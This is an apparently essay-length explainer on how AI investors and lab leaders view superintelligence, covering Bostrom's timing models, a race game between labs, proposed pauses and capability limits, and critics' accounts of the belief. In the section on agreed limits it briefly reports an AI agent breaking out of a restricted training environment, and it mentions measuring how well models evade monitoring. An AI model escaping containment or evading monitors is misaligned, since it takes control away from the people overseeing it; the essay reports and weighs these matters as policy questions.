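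A scientist can work on AI without believing that our time decides the future. At the Royal Society in 2015, Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Google, why he worked on AI if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He did not expect human-level AI before 2070.

Zuckerberg used to be a sceptic. By 2016 he had called fears like Musk's "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient to people "unless we really mess something up". He thought disease or violence much more likely to cause a disaster than AI. Yet in 2025 he was promising superintelligence for everyone and calling the rest of the decade decisive. He had never campaigned against the danger of AI, as Musk and Altman once did.

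## What have investors made of it?

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz put money into AI companies and safety research because they feared what AI might do. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Masayoshi Son expect superintelligence soon and have invested accordingly. Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel have also backed AI companies, but they think the people who want to restrain AI are a greater danger than AI itself. All of them think AI is about to change the world. Yet most of the money now going into AI comes from large technology companies, which have more ordinary reasons to spend it.

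### Paying for what they fear

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Fortune (2020) reported that his early investment in DeepMind first made him afraid of superhuman AI. Tallinn has usually traced that fear to Yudkowsky's essays, which he read in 2009, before DeepMind existed. His investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in 2014, which made the fund's stake worth about $6 million.

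According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Tallinn invests in AI companies mainly to have "a voice of concern from the inside". In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, among the other investors.

Tallinn has also argued that he can give more away when he is richer, and that his giving matters more if AI advances quickly. He will have more money if it does, and if AI stalls, his shares may do badly but safety research will be less urgent. This hedge is sensible as long as his grants can make up for however much his investments speed AI up. Some effective altruists think he and others should have refused to help another company join the AI race.

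The grants are better evidence of his motives, because they earn him nothing. Longterm Wiki puts his giving in 2024 at about $51 million, which made him the second-largest funder of AI safety after Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gives away the fortune Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient also pays for malaria prevention and better treatment of farm animals. A donor who fully accepted Bostrom's sums about future lives would have trouble justifying either, so Moskovitz seems to accept the case for AI safety without letting it override everything else.

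Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent faster than either of them. According to the EA Forum, he led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. In February of that year he launched the FTX Future Fund, a charity for improving the long-run future, with MacAskill as an adviser. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. In November FTX collapsed and the fund's staff resigned. Bankman-Fried had been using his customers' deposits, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

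In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, well over twice what they had cost. Bankman-Fried's motives are hard to judge from the purchase, because someone who wanted to make AI safe and someone who only wanted to get rich could both have made it.

### Betting on the date

Aschenbrenner, whose economic model of existential risk came out in 2020, was on the Future Fund's staff. *His Wedding Guests Were Arriving* (Jin, Rudegeair and colleagues, 2026) describes him as an early convert to effective altruism. After FTX collapsed, he worked at OpenAI, which fired him and accused him of leaking sensitive information.

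In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2027 and reach superintelligence by 2030, as Cassidy (2026) recounts in *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* Much like Bostrom, he also argued that superintelligence would give whoever led the field a decisive military advantage. Bostrom had asked his readers to work on controlling such a machine, but Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund.

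The fund, also called Situational Awareness, bought shares in companies that supply data centres and bet against software companies that AI might replace. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a blog post by Varun (2026), gives its returns. The last column shows what $100 invested at the end of March 2025 would have become.

| Period | Return | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | +67% | $167 |
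| July–September 2025 | +33% | $222 |
| October–December 2025 | +56% | $346 |
| January–June 2026 | +439% | $1,868 |
| July–September 2026 | −65% | $654 |

An early investor still had more than six times their original investment, but someone who invested $100 at the end of June 2026 had $35 left three months later.

The fund had borrowed heavily. The journalist Hugh Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports leverage of up to 400 per cent, or about four dollars of investments for every dollar of the fund's own. At that level, a 17 per cent fall in the investments wipes out about two-thirds of the fund's capital, and a 25 per cent fall wipes out all of it. When chip shares fell in July, the banks demanded cash, and Aschenbrenner had to sell most of his publicly traded shares to a rival, Citadel, at a discount. The fund's assets dropped from $45 billion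 to around $10 billion.

He has since become more confident about AI. In a letter to investors on 24 November, he forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026). As steps towards this, he expects Anthropic's model Claude to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95 per cent by that November, according to a Chinese report on the letter, 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026). He admits that he assumed the curve behind this forecast and has not fitted it to data.

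He also predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together be earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and that four-fifths of S&P 500 companies will lose most of their value. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October 2026.

After Anthropic went public, the fund had about 70 per cent of its money in public companies and 30 per cent in private ones, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The Anthropic stake it bought in early 2025 had risen almost fifteenfold in value. The fund's bets also include the memory-chip makers SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk and the power company Bloom Energy, 虎嗅网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员阿申布伦纳：AI已开始加速自身研发，2028年或迎来超级智能* (2026). The US holdings it had to disclose were worth $1.58 billion at the end of September.

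Aschenbrenner says he has stopped borrowing for now. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," he told his investors, meaning the risk of the fund collapsing. This rule, which he had broken in July, is close to Bostrom's maxipok, since both accept losses you can recover from and avoid the one you can't.

Musk commented that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence but that timing matters a lot to an investor. This seems fair. Several predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay have come true, including enormous spending on data centres, and his returns are evidence that he foresaw the demand for chips earlier than most people did. The returns are not evidence either way about whether this is the most influential time in history. Someone who believes in the hinge of history has no special reason to buy memory chips unless they plan to use the profits to influence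 what happens.

In June 2024 Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told its shareholders that he thought he had been born to bring about superintelligence, and that within ten years it could be 10,000 times smarter than people. The following January he and Sam Altman were at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years.

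Kageyama (2026) reports in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* that SoftBank lost 1.1 trillion yen ($7 billion) between July and September 2026. It made a profit of 2.5 trillion yen in the same months a year earlier. According to Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026), $3.7 billion of the loss came from changes to SoftBank's plans to buy power equipment for American data centres. Yoshimitsu Goto, the chief financial officer, said SoftBank had rushed to secure scarce equipment.

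Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would hurry like this, but so would anyone afraid of losing their place in a growing market. Son also made very large bets on the internet in the 1990s, long before he talked about superintelligence in this way. His beliefs may have influenced which company he backed more than how much he was willing to risk.

### Fear as the enemy

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in January 2026 that it had raised more than $15 billion. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 ends with a list of enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. As 404 Media reported, he describes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that has lasted six decades under various names. He lists "existential risk" first among those names, although Bostrom introduced the term only in 2002.

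Andreessen thinks the present is an unusual time. In his manifesto, which Fortune (2023) described as a defence of "infinite growth and libertarian capitalism", he predicts an "intelligence takeoff". He also argues that people who slow AI down are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". Bostrom made a similar point about what is lost through delay in *Astronomical Waste*, but concluded that safety should come before speed. Andreessen can reject that conclusion if he thinks the risk from AI is close to zero, but he would then disagree with Bostrom about the size of the danger, not about whether AI matters enormously.

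Thiel has moved much further from where he started. Two of DeepMind's founders met him while looking for an investor at the Singularity Summit in 2010, and he became one of the company's first backers. In 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false saviour who rules the world before the end of time. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he named Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. Fortune (2026) explains that Thiel thinks they are naively helping to create the treaties and AI moratoriums a future tyrant would need, without meaning harm.

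The dispute with Bostrom is partly about his paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". In a Hoover Institution interview with Thiel recorded in October 2024, the host read out a passage from the paper that calls for "effective global governance". According to the transcript on The Singju Post, the host compared the passage with a 1946 film that offered viewers a choice between destruction and one world, and Thiel agreed that it was the same idea.

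Thiel has found a real weakness in Bostrom's proposal, but Bostrom had already warned of it, and he lists permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Thiel expects the danger this century and told his audience that "there are choices we have to make" to resist it. That is closer to the idea of a hinge of history than anything in Andreessen's manifesto. The critics at Arc Magazine think Thiel's Antichrist is simply anyone who opposes people like him.

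Even so, Thiel doesn't always invest as if AI were about to decide everything. His hedge fund sold all its shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, worth about $100 million, in the third quarter of 2025, according to a securities filing. He could still expect a struggle over the future of civilisation, and may simply have thought the shares were too expensive.

### Where most of the money comes from

All these sums are small compared with the technology companies' spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At a rate of $740 billion a year, the four companies would spend the equivalent of Tallinn's $51 million in about 36 minutes, though not all of their spending is for AI.

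Technology executives have mostly given shareholders commercial reasons for spending on AI. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that his company's risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than its risk of investing too much. He said that if Alphabet built too many data centres, it could use them for other things. A company that builds too few may lose its customers to a rival. These are good reasons to spend whether or not AI ever becomes superintelligent.

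On Meta's earnings call in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said the company was building computing capacity early so that it would be ready if superintelligence came sooner than expected. If it took longer, he said, Meta could use the extra computers in its existing business, which is mostly advertising. His belief in superintelligence may explain why Meta is building so quickly, but he also gave shareholders a reason to accept the spending even if they didn't share that belief.

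Finance has also helped drive the boom, which Cassidy compares with the stages of a bubble described by the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. A new technology excites investors, credit expands, and people who missed the early gains rush in before prices fall. Neither the investors nor the lenders need a view about the distant future. The banks that lent to Aschenbrenner wanted interest and fees, and they asked for their money when his shares fell.

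Share prices fell again in the autumn. An index of American chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Hedgeweek attributes the October fall to worries about high valuations and about whether companies could keep spending so much on infrastructure. Investors with these worries can still expect superintelligence, because competition might leave most of its benefits with customers. Aschenbrenner himself expects Nvidia to lose its lead. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents his letter as a sign that Silicon Valley and Wall Street are moving apart. Share prices are a poor test of Bostrom's worst fear, human extinction, because no investor would survive to profit from betting on it.

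Belief probably mattered most when AI companies were small and had little to sell. In 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million from a group led by an investor who feared AI, and by the summer of 2026 investors valued the company at nearly $1 trillion. Its success, like OpenAI's, gave larger companies a market to compete for. The larger companies might have developed that market anyway, since Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

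## If this is the hinge, should AI be hurried, delayed or stopped?

Jaan Tallinn and Marc Andreessen both expect AI to transform the world, but Tallinn pays for research into its dangers and Andreessen thinks slowing it down causes deaths. The hinge claim can't settle their dispute. If people alive now have unusual influence over the future, they can do more than usual to improve it or ruin it. Someone who believes this could want superintelligence next year, next century or never. The choice also depends on whose lives count, how quickly researchers can make AI safer and what rivals do in the meantime.

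### Waiting for safety

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A longtermist who accepts that estimate should be in no hurry to build AI. But waiting that long would not be safe, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease might come first.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against each other. Each year of waiting makes the launch of superintelligence safer but exposes humanity to other dangers for another year. The best time to launch is when one more year would add as much danger as it removed. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity.

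Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk every year. Suppose also that other existential risks add up to 0.1 per cent a year, a little more than Ord's estimates imply, and that a successful launch would end them. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival should then wait about 17 years, until the risk from AI had fallen to 0.45 per cent. After that, waiting another year would reduce the AI risk by less than the 0.1 percentage points that the other risks would add.

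Delaying AI is worthwhile only if safety research keeps making progress in the meantime. If safety researchers need to study more advanced models, as Anthropic's founders argued, a halt to building AI would also slow that research.

### Should the careful build it first?

Altman argued to Musk in 2015 that somebody would build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be someone other than Google. Two years earlier, Bostrom had co-written a paper on what happens when several teams reason like this.

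*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

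A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, but if it is 1, each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Each team can improve its chances by cutting its precautions a little, and the others then have a reason to cut theirs. This continues until no team can do better by changing its own level of safety, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the equilibrium is

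safety = *µ*/(*en*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1. In that case, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the most skilled team's advantage over the least skilled.

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
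| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely here. But extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then likely to be a team skilled enough to win while being careful.

It is dangerous for teams to know how skilled they are, because they can then tell when they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak will cut its precautions to catch up. When everyone's skill is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. A fully hostile leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, but one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1 and has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster. This is worrying when the leading AI companies are only months apart.

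The paper doesn't consider a team that refuses to cut corners, but adding one is easy. Suppose there are two fully hostile teams, *µ* is 1, nobody knows how skilled anyone is, and one team always takes full precautions. If the other team knows this, its best choice is a safety level of 0.82. It then wins two races out of three, and the chance of disaster is 12 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when both teams cut corners. But if the careful team had stayed out, its rival would have taken every precaution, having nobody to beat, and there would have been no risk.

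The case for building first therefore holds only if a rival would be careless even without competition, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger. Suppose the rival's safety level is 0.5 whatever anyone else does. A fully careful team that joins the race then lowers the chance of disaster from 50 to 44 per cent. The improvement is small because the team's caution makes it lose seven races out of eight. The team would help more if it were much more skilled than its rival, or if being careful didn't slow it down.

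In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and others then compete with it on safety. He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. But by the time he published the essay in September 2026, he no longer thought this strategy was enough. AI had advanced so fast since about the summer that he wanted companies to slow down and give safety work time to catch up.

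### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* (2014) by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from "an impersonal and secular perspective". An impersonal perspective counts people who may never exist. But the reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 27* shows that the book also repeated his 2003 point that people alive today have a reason to want faster technological progress.

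In his next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposed that the arrival of superintelligence had gone well and asked what people would do with their lives in a "solved world", where machines could do every job better than humans. He spends far more time on what people could gain than he did in *Superintelligence*, though he doesn't argue that things will go well.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), subtitled "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", bases an argument about timing on these gains. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

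His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

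Besides launching AI now or never, people could launch it later, when it is safer, and Bostrom's next model includes this option. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year. An immediate launch gives people alive today an average of 1,120 more years. Waiting ten years gives them 1,076, because in his model more than a fifth of them die before the launch. The best choice is to wait 3.2 years and launch at a risk of about 10 per cent, which gives them 1,169.

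On the same assumptions about AI, a longtermist should wait 17 years. Bostrom reaches a different answer because he counts only people alive today. In his 2003 argument, humanity lost almost nothing from a short delay, since it would still have nearly all of its billions of years. But a person who dies during the delay loses everything that superintelligence could have given them. People alive today also gain nothing in this model from the survival of later generations.

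Bostrom overstates the cost of a short delay. He gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, 1 in 40, although most people now alive are far from the end of their lives. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 per cent of the population a year, not 2.5 per cent. With the lower rate, his formula recommends a much longer wait:

| Who counts | What each year of waiting costs | Best wait | Risk at launch |
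|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of them die | 3.2 years | 10% |
| People alive today, at the actual death rate | 0.75% of them die | 8.6 years | 3% |
| All future generations | 0.1% risk of another existential catastrophe | 17 years | 0.45% |

The second wait should be slightly shorter, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged. But the correction still moves Bostrom's answer a good part of the way towards the longtermist's.

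His later models account for people's caution about risk, which lengthens the optimal delay. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Giving priority to the worst-off usually shortens the delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom also distinguishes the time before AGI is ready from a possible pause between that point and its full release. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI is ready, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. The very rapid progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress. His advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his scenarios he would speed up the work before AGI is ready, and he often recommends a pause of several months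 or a few years once it is.

He warns that a pause could also go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to secret military projects, or the authority that enforced the pause might become a tyranny. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause would end on its own when a rival caught up. But he admits this leaves little time if the leader is only a few months ahead.

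### What his critics say

In its May 2026 interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, WIRED introduced Bostrom as a former "doomer godfather" and described his paper as an argument that "a small chance" of annihilation might be worth the risk. That makes the paper sound much milder than it is, since in his simplest model any risk below 97 per cent is worth taking.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls support for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI might kill him before he turns 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, someone his age should want superintelligence sooner than a younger person should. But Häggström can accept that reasoning and still oppose the rush if he thinks the risk is much higher, or that a delay would reduce it more. People also care about more than their own life expectancy,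 as Bostrom points out.

Another objection is that some people would die so that others could live longer. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can be read as the share of people who die, as well as the chance that everyone does. Under his simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would then be acceptable, because the survivors' 1,400 years would bring the average to 56. A longer average life is clearly not enough to justify that. Bostrom offers this simple model only as a calculation of life expectancy and considers fairness later in the paper, but people who quote the 97 per cent are likely to leave out both points.

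A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong made a similar prediction, that people would ignore the paper's caveats and remember the surgery and the harbour as reasons to hurry. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated ethics and wanted to work out what it implies.

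That is a fair reason to start with the interests of people alive today, since governments don't usually give much weight to people who might live in a million years. But Bostrom had originally planned to analyse the risk to humanity's whole future as well. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left this for later work "which might never get done". Without that analysis, the paper doesn't show that a longtermist should want AI developed quickly, and the last row of the table above suggests that one shouldn't.

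### Calls to stop

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly bring doom. Bostrom notes that the treaty would have no time limit, but that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to build it safely.

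They disagree with Bostrom partly about the size of the risk, but a higher estimate doesn't necessarily justify a long ban if only people alive today count. Suppose the risk is 99 per cent now. If research cuts it by a fifth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about ten years. If research cuts it by only 2 per cent a year, the best wait is about 30 years. People should then launch the AI despite a 54 per cent chance of killing everyone, which almost nobody who cared about humanity's survival would accept.

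In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. People can support this ban without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and the ban would be lifted if its conditions were met. But scientists might never agree, in which case the ban could cause the permanent loss that Bostrom fears.

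A ban would also be hard to enforce. Researchers who have drafted an international agreement to stop superintelligence believe it would work technically if countries adopted it today. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet and that better AI methods could make the agreement less effective. Waiting could therefore make a ban harder to enforce, even if more people supported it by then.

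### Agreed limits

Employees of leading AI companies have begun to ask for something short of a ban. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to control the pace of AI, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call human control "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason for limits. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards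 before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

They want common rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. In September an AI agent had broken out of a restricted training environment, and they said OpenAI then paused training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". This is the problem in the race model, where a team that takes precautions alone usually loses. But their proposal doesn't include a first limit, an inspector or a penalty for companies that break the rules.

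It does include a way to measure progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had recommended perplexity eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text equals that of a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) also published OpenAI's scores, though he recognised that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. In the race model, such knowledge can make teams take more risks. But without a shared measure, companies would find it hard to agree on a limit or notice when somebody broke it.

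Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures. He used pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Companies first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan mainly objected that loss measures only pretraining.

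凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. And if companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models goals their developers didn't intend.

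These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but a limit on it might still slow AI down. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best ones did. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress much less, since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

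Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is the most relevant to the intelligence explosion, and Anthropic has promised a small restriction on it. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei announced this on 30 November, a few hours before Altman and Brockman published their proposal. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

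Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the slowdown Amodei offers is almost nothing. He compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the odds of disaster depend on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, including whether developers hold a model back when something looks wrong.

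Amodei is right that developers can change the odds, but two weeks is very little time to do so, as Häggström says. It is short even compared with the pauses of months or years that Bostrom often recommends in his paper once AGI is ready. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a first small step. The companies have not yet agreed how much risk they would accept before taking the next step in AI. On the figures above, it could be anywhere from less than half a per cent to 10 per cent, depending on whose lives they count.

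## Do AI leaders hold the view for its arguments or because it suits them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for AI development to slow down, but they keep selling AI. Many critics doubt that argument alone convinced the companies' leaders that AI will decide the future. Some trace the belief to an old ideology, others compare it to a religion, and others point to financial incentives. Believers say that the arguments persuaded a few people early on and that AI's progress then persuaded many more.

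The origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true, but motives matter to people who take AI executives' word for it instead of checking the arguments. Suppose 90 per cent of executives would call AI decisive if it were, and 60 per cent would say so even if it weren't, because it helps them raise money. An executive's statement would then have a Bayes factor of only 1.5, which would raise a listener's confidence from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

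### Who believed it before it paid?

Executives who sincerely hold the view should say much the same in private as in public, and sometimes accept losses because of it. It is also a good sign if they held it before there was money in it, as Dario Amodei seems to have done. According to a November 2026 New York Times profile, quoted in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), Amodei told a visiting friend about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* one night at Princeton in 2007, and said that the Singularity could happen within their lifetimes.

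| Person | Date | View | Stake in advanced AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2007 | The Singularity could come in his lifetime | None: he was a doctoral student |
| Legg | 2008 | Machine superintelligence deserved a doctoral thesis | DeepMind did not exist yet |
| Altman | Early 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity | He ran an investor in startups, and OpenAI came later that year |
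| Zuckerberg | 2025 | The rest of the decade is decisive | Meta was already spending heavily on AI |

Amodei and Legg can't have taken up the idea to promote their companies. Zuckerberg's timing looks more convenient, although nine years of AI progress could also explain why he takes superintelligence more seriously than he did in 2016.

OpenAI's founders sounded just as worried in their private emails as in public, which suggests that their belief was sincere. But it could also serve their ambitions. In the same emails, they worried that one person would control AGI while arguing over which of them should run the company building it.

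There is also some evidence of AI leaders acting on the view against their financial interest. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information, reports that before GPT-3's training began, Amodei's safety team at OpenAI worried that the model might reach AGI. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. GPT-3 fell far short of AGI, but the delay suggests that the team's worry was sincere.

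Anthropic's advertising is weaker evidence. A director suggested a campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs, but Amodei refused. Anthropic later ran a World Cup commercial that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. Some investors may have disliked this, but warning that a product is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful.

### An ideology with ancestors

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres think the belief comes from seven overlapping ideologies. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmism, the least familiar, hopes that people will merge with machines and spread through space.)

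In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build AGI grew out of twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They say that eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability remain widespread among the people pursuing AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can make safe, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything.

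Much of this lineage is real. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sandberg all came from the extropian scene, and Bostrom sent the extropians' mailing list the racist email he has since repudiated. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959.

The theory has more trouble explaining why people in the bundle disagree so sharply. Yudkowsky wants to ban advanced AI, Andreessen thinks slowing it down costs lives, and many effective altruists donate to malaria prevention. Other people reached similar conclusions in a different way. Parfit wrote about the importance of the next few centuries in 1984, before the extropians started their mailing list. The argument about value lock-in also doesn't depend on believing that some people are better than others.

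Torres's own history is a further difficulty, because Torres seems to have accepted an argument despite strongly disliking its conclusion, as the believers say they did. Torres read Kurzweil's book in about 2006 and was horrified, but gradually came to accept that nothing could stop the technology, and ten years later worked as a research assistant on the sequel. Torres now rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable.

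### A faith in new dress

The science writer Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley's hopes of immortality and space empires in *More Everything Forever* (2025). *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell's (2025) review of the book, compares AGI to the Philosopher's Stone. Alchemists expected the stone to transmute substances, heal diseases and prolong life, much as Amodei expects AI to transform materials science, cure most cancers and double the human lifespan.

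Farrell also recalls the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work hard and accumulate capital, which helped start the modern economy. He suggests that the dream of eternal life may likewise have led people to fund AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative. He thinks the great majority of believers are "not unusually hypocritical".

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, complains that people treat the believers' conclusions as settled fact and ignore their stranger beliefs. An Anthropic investor told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

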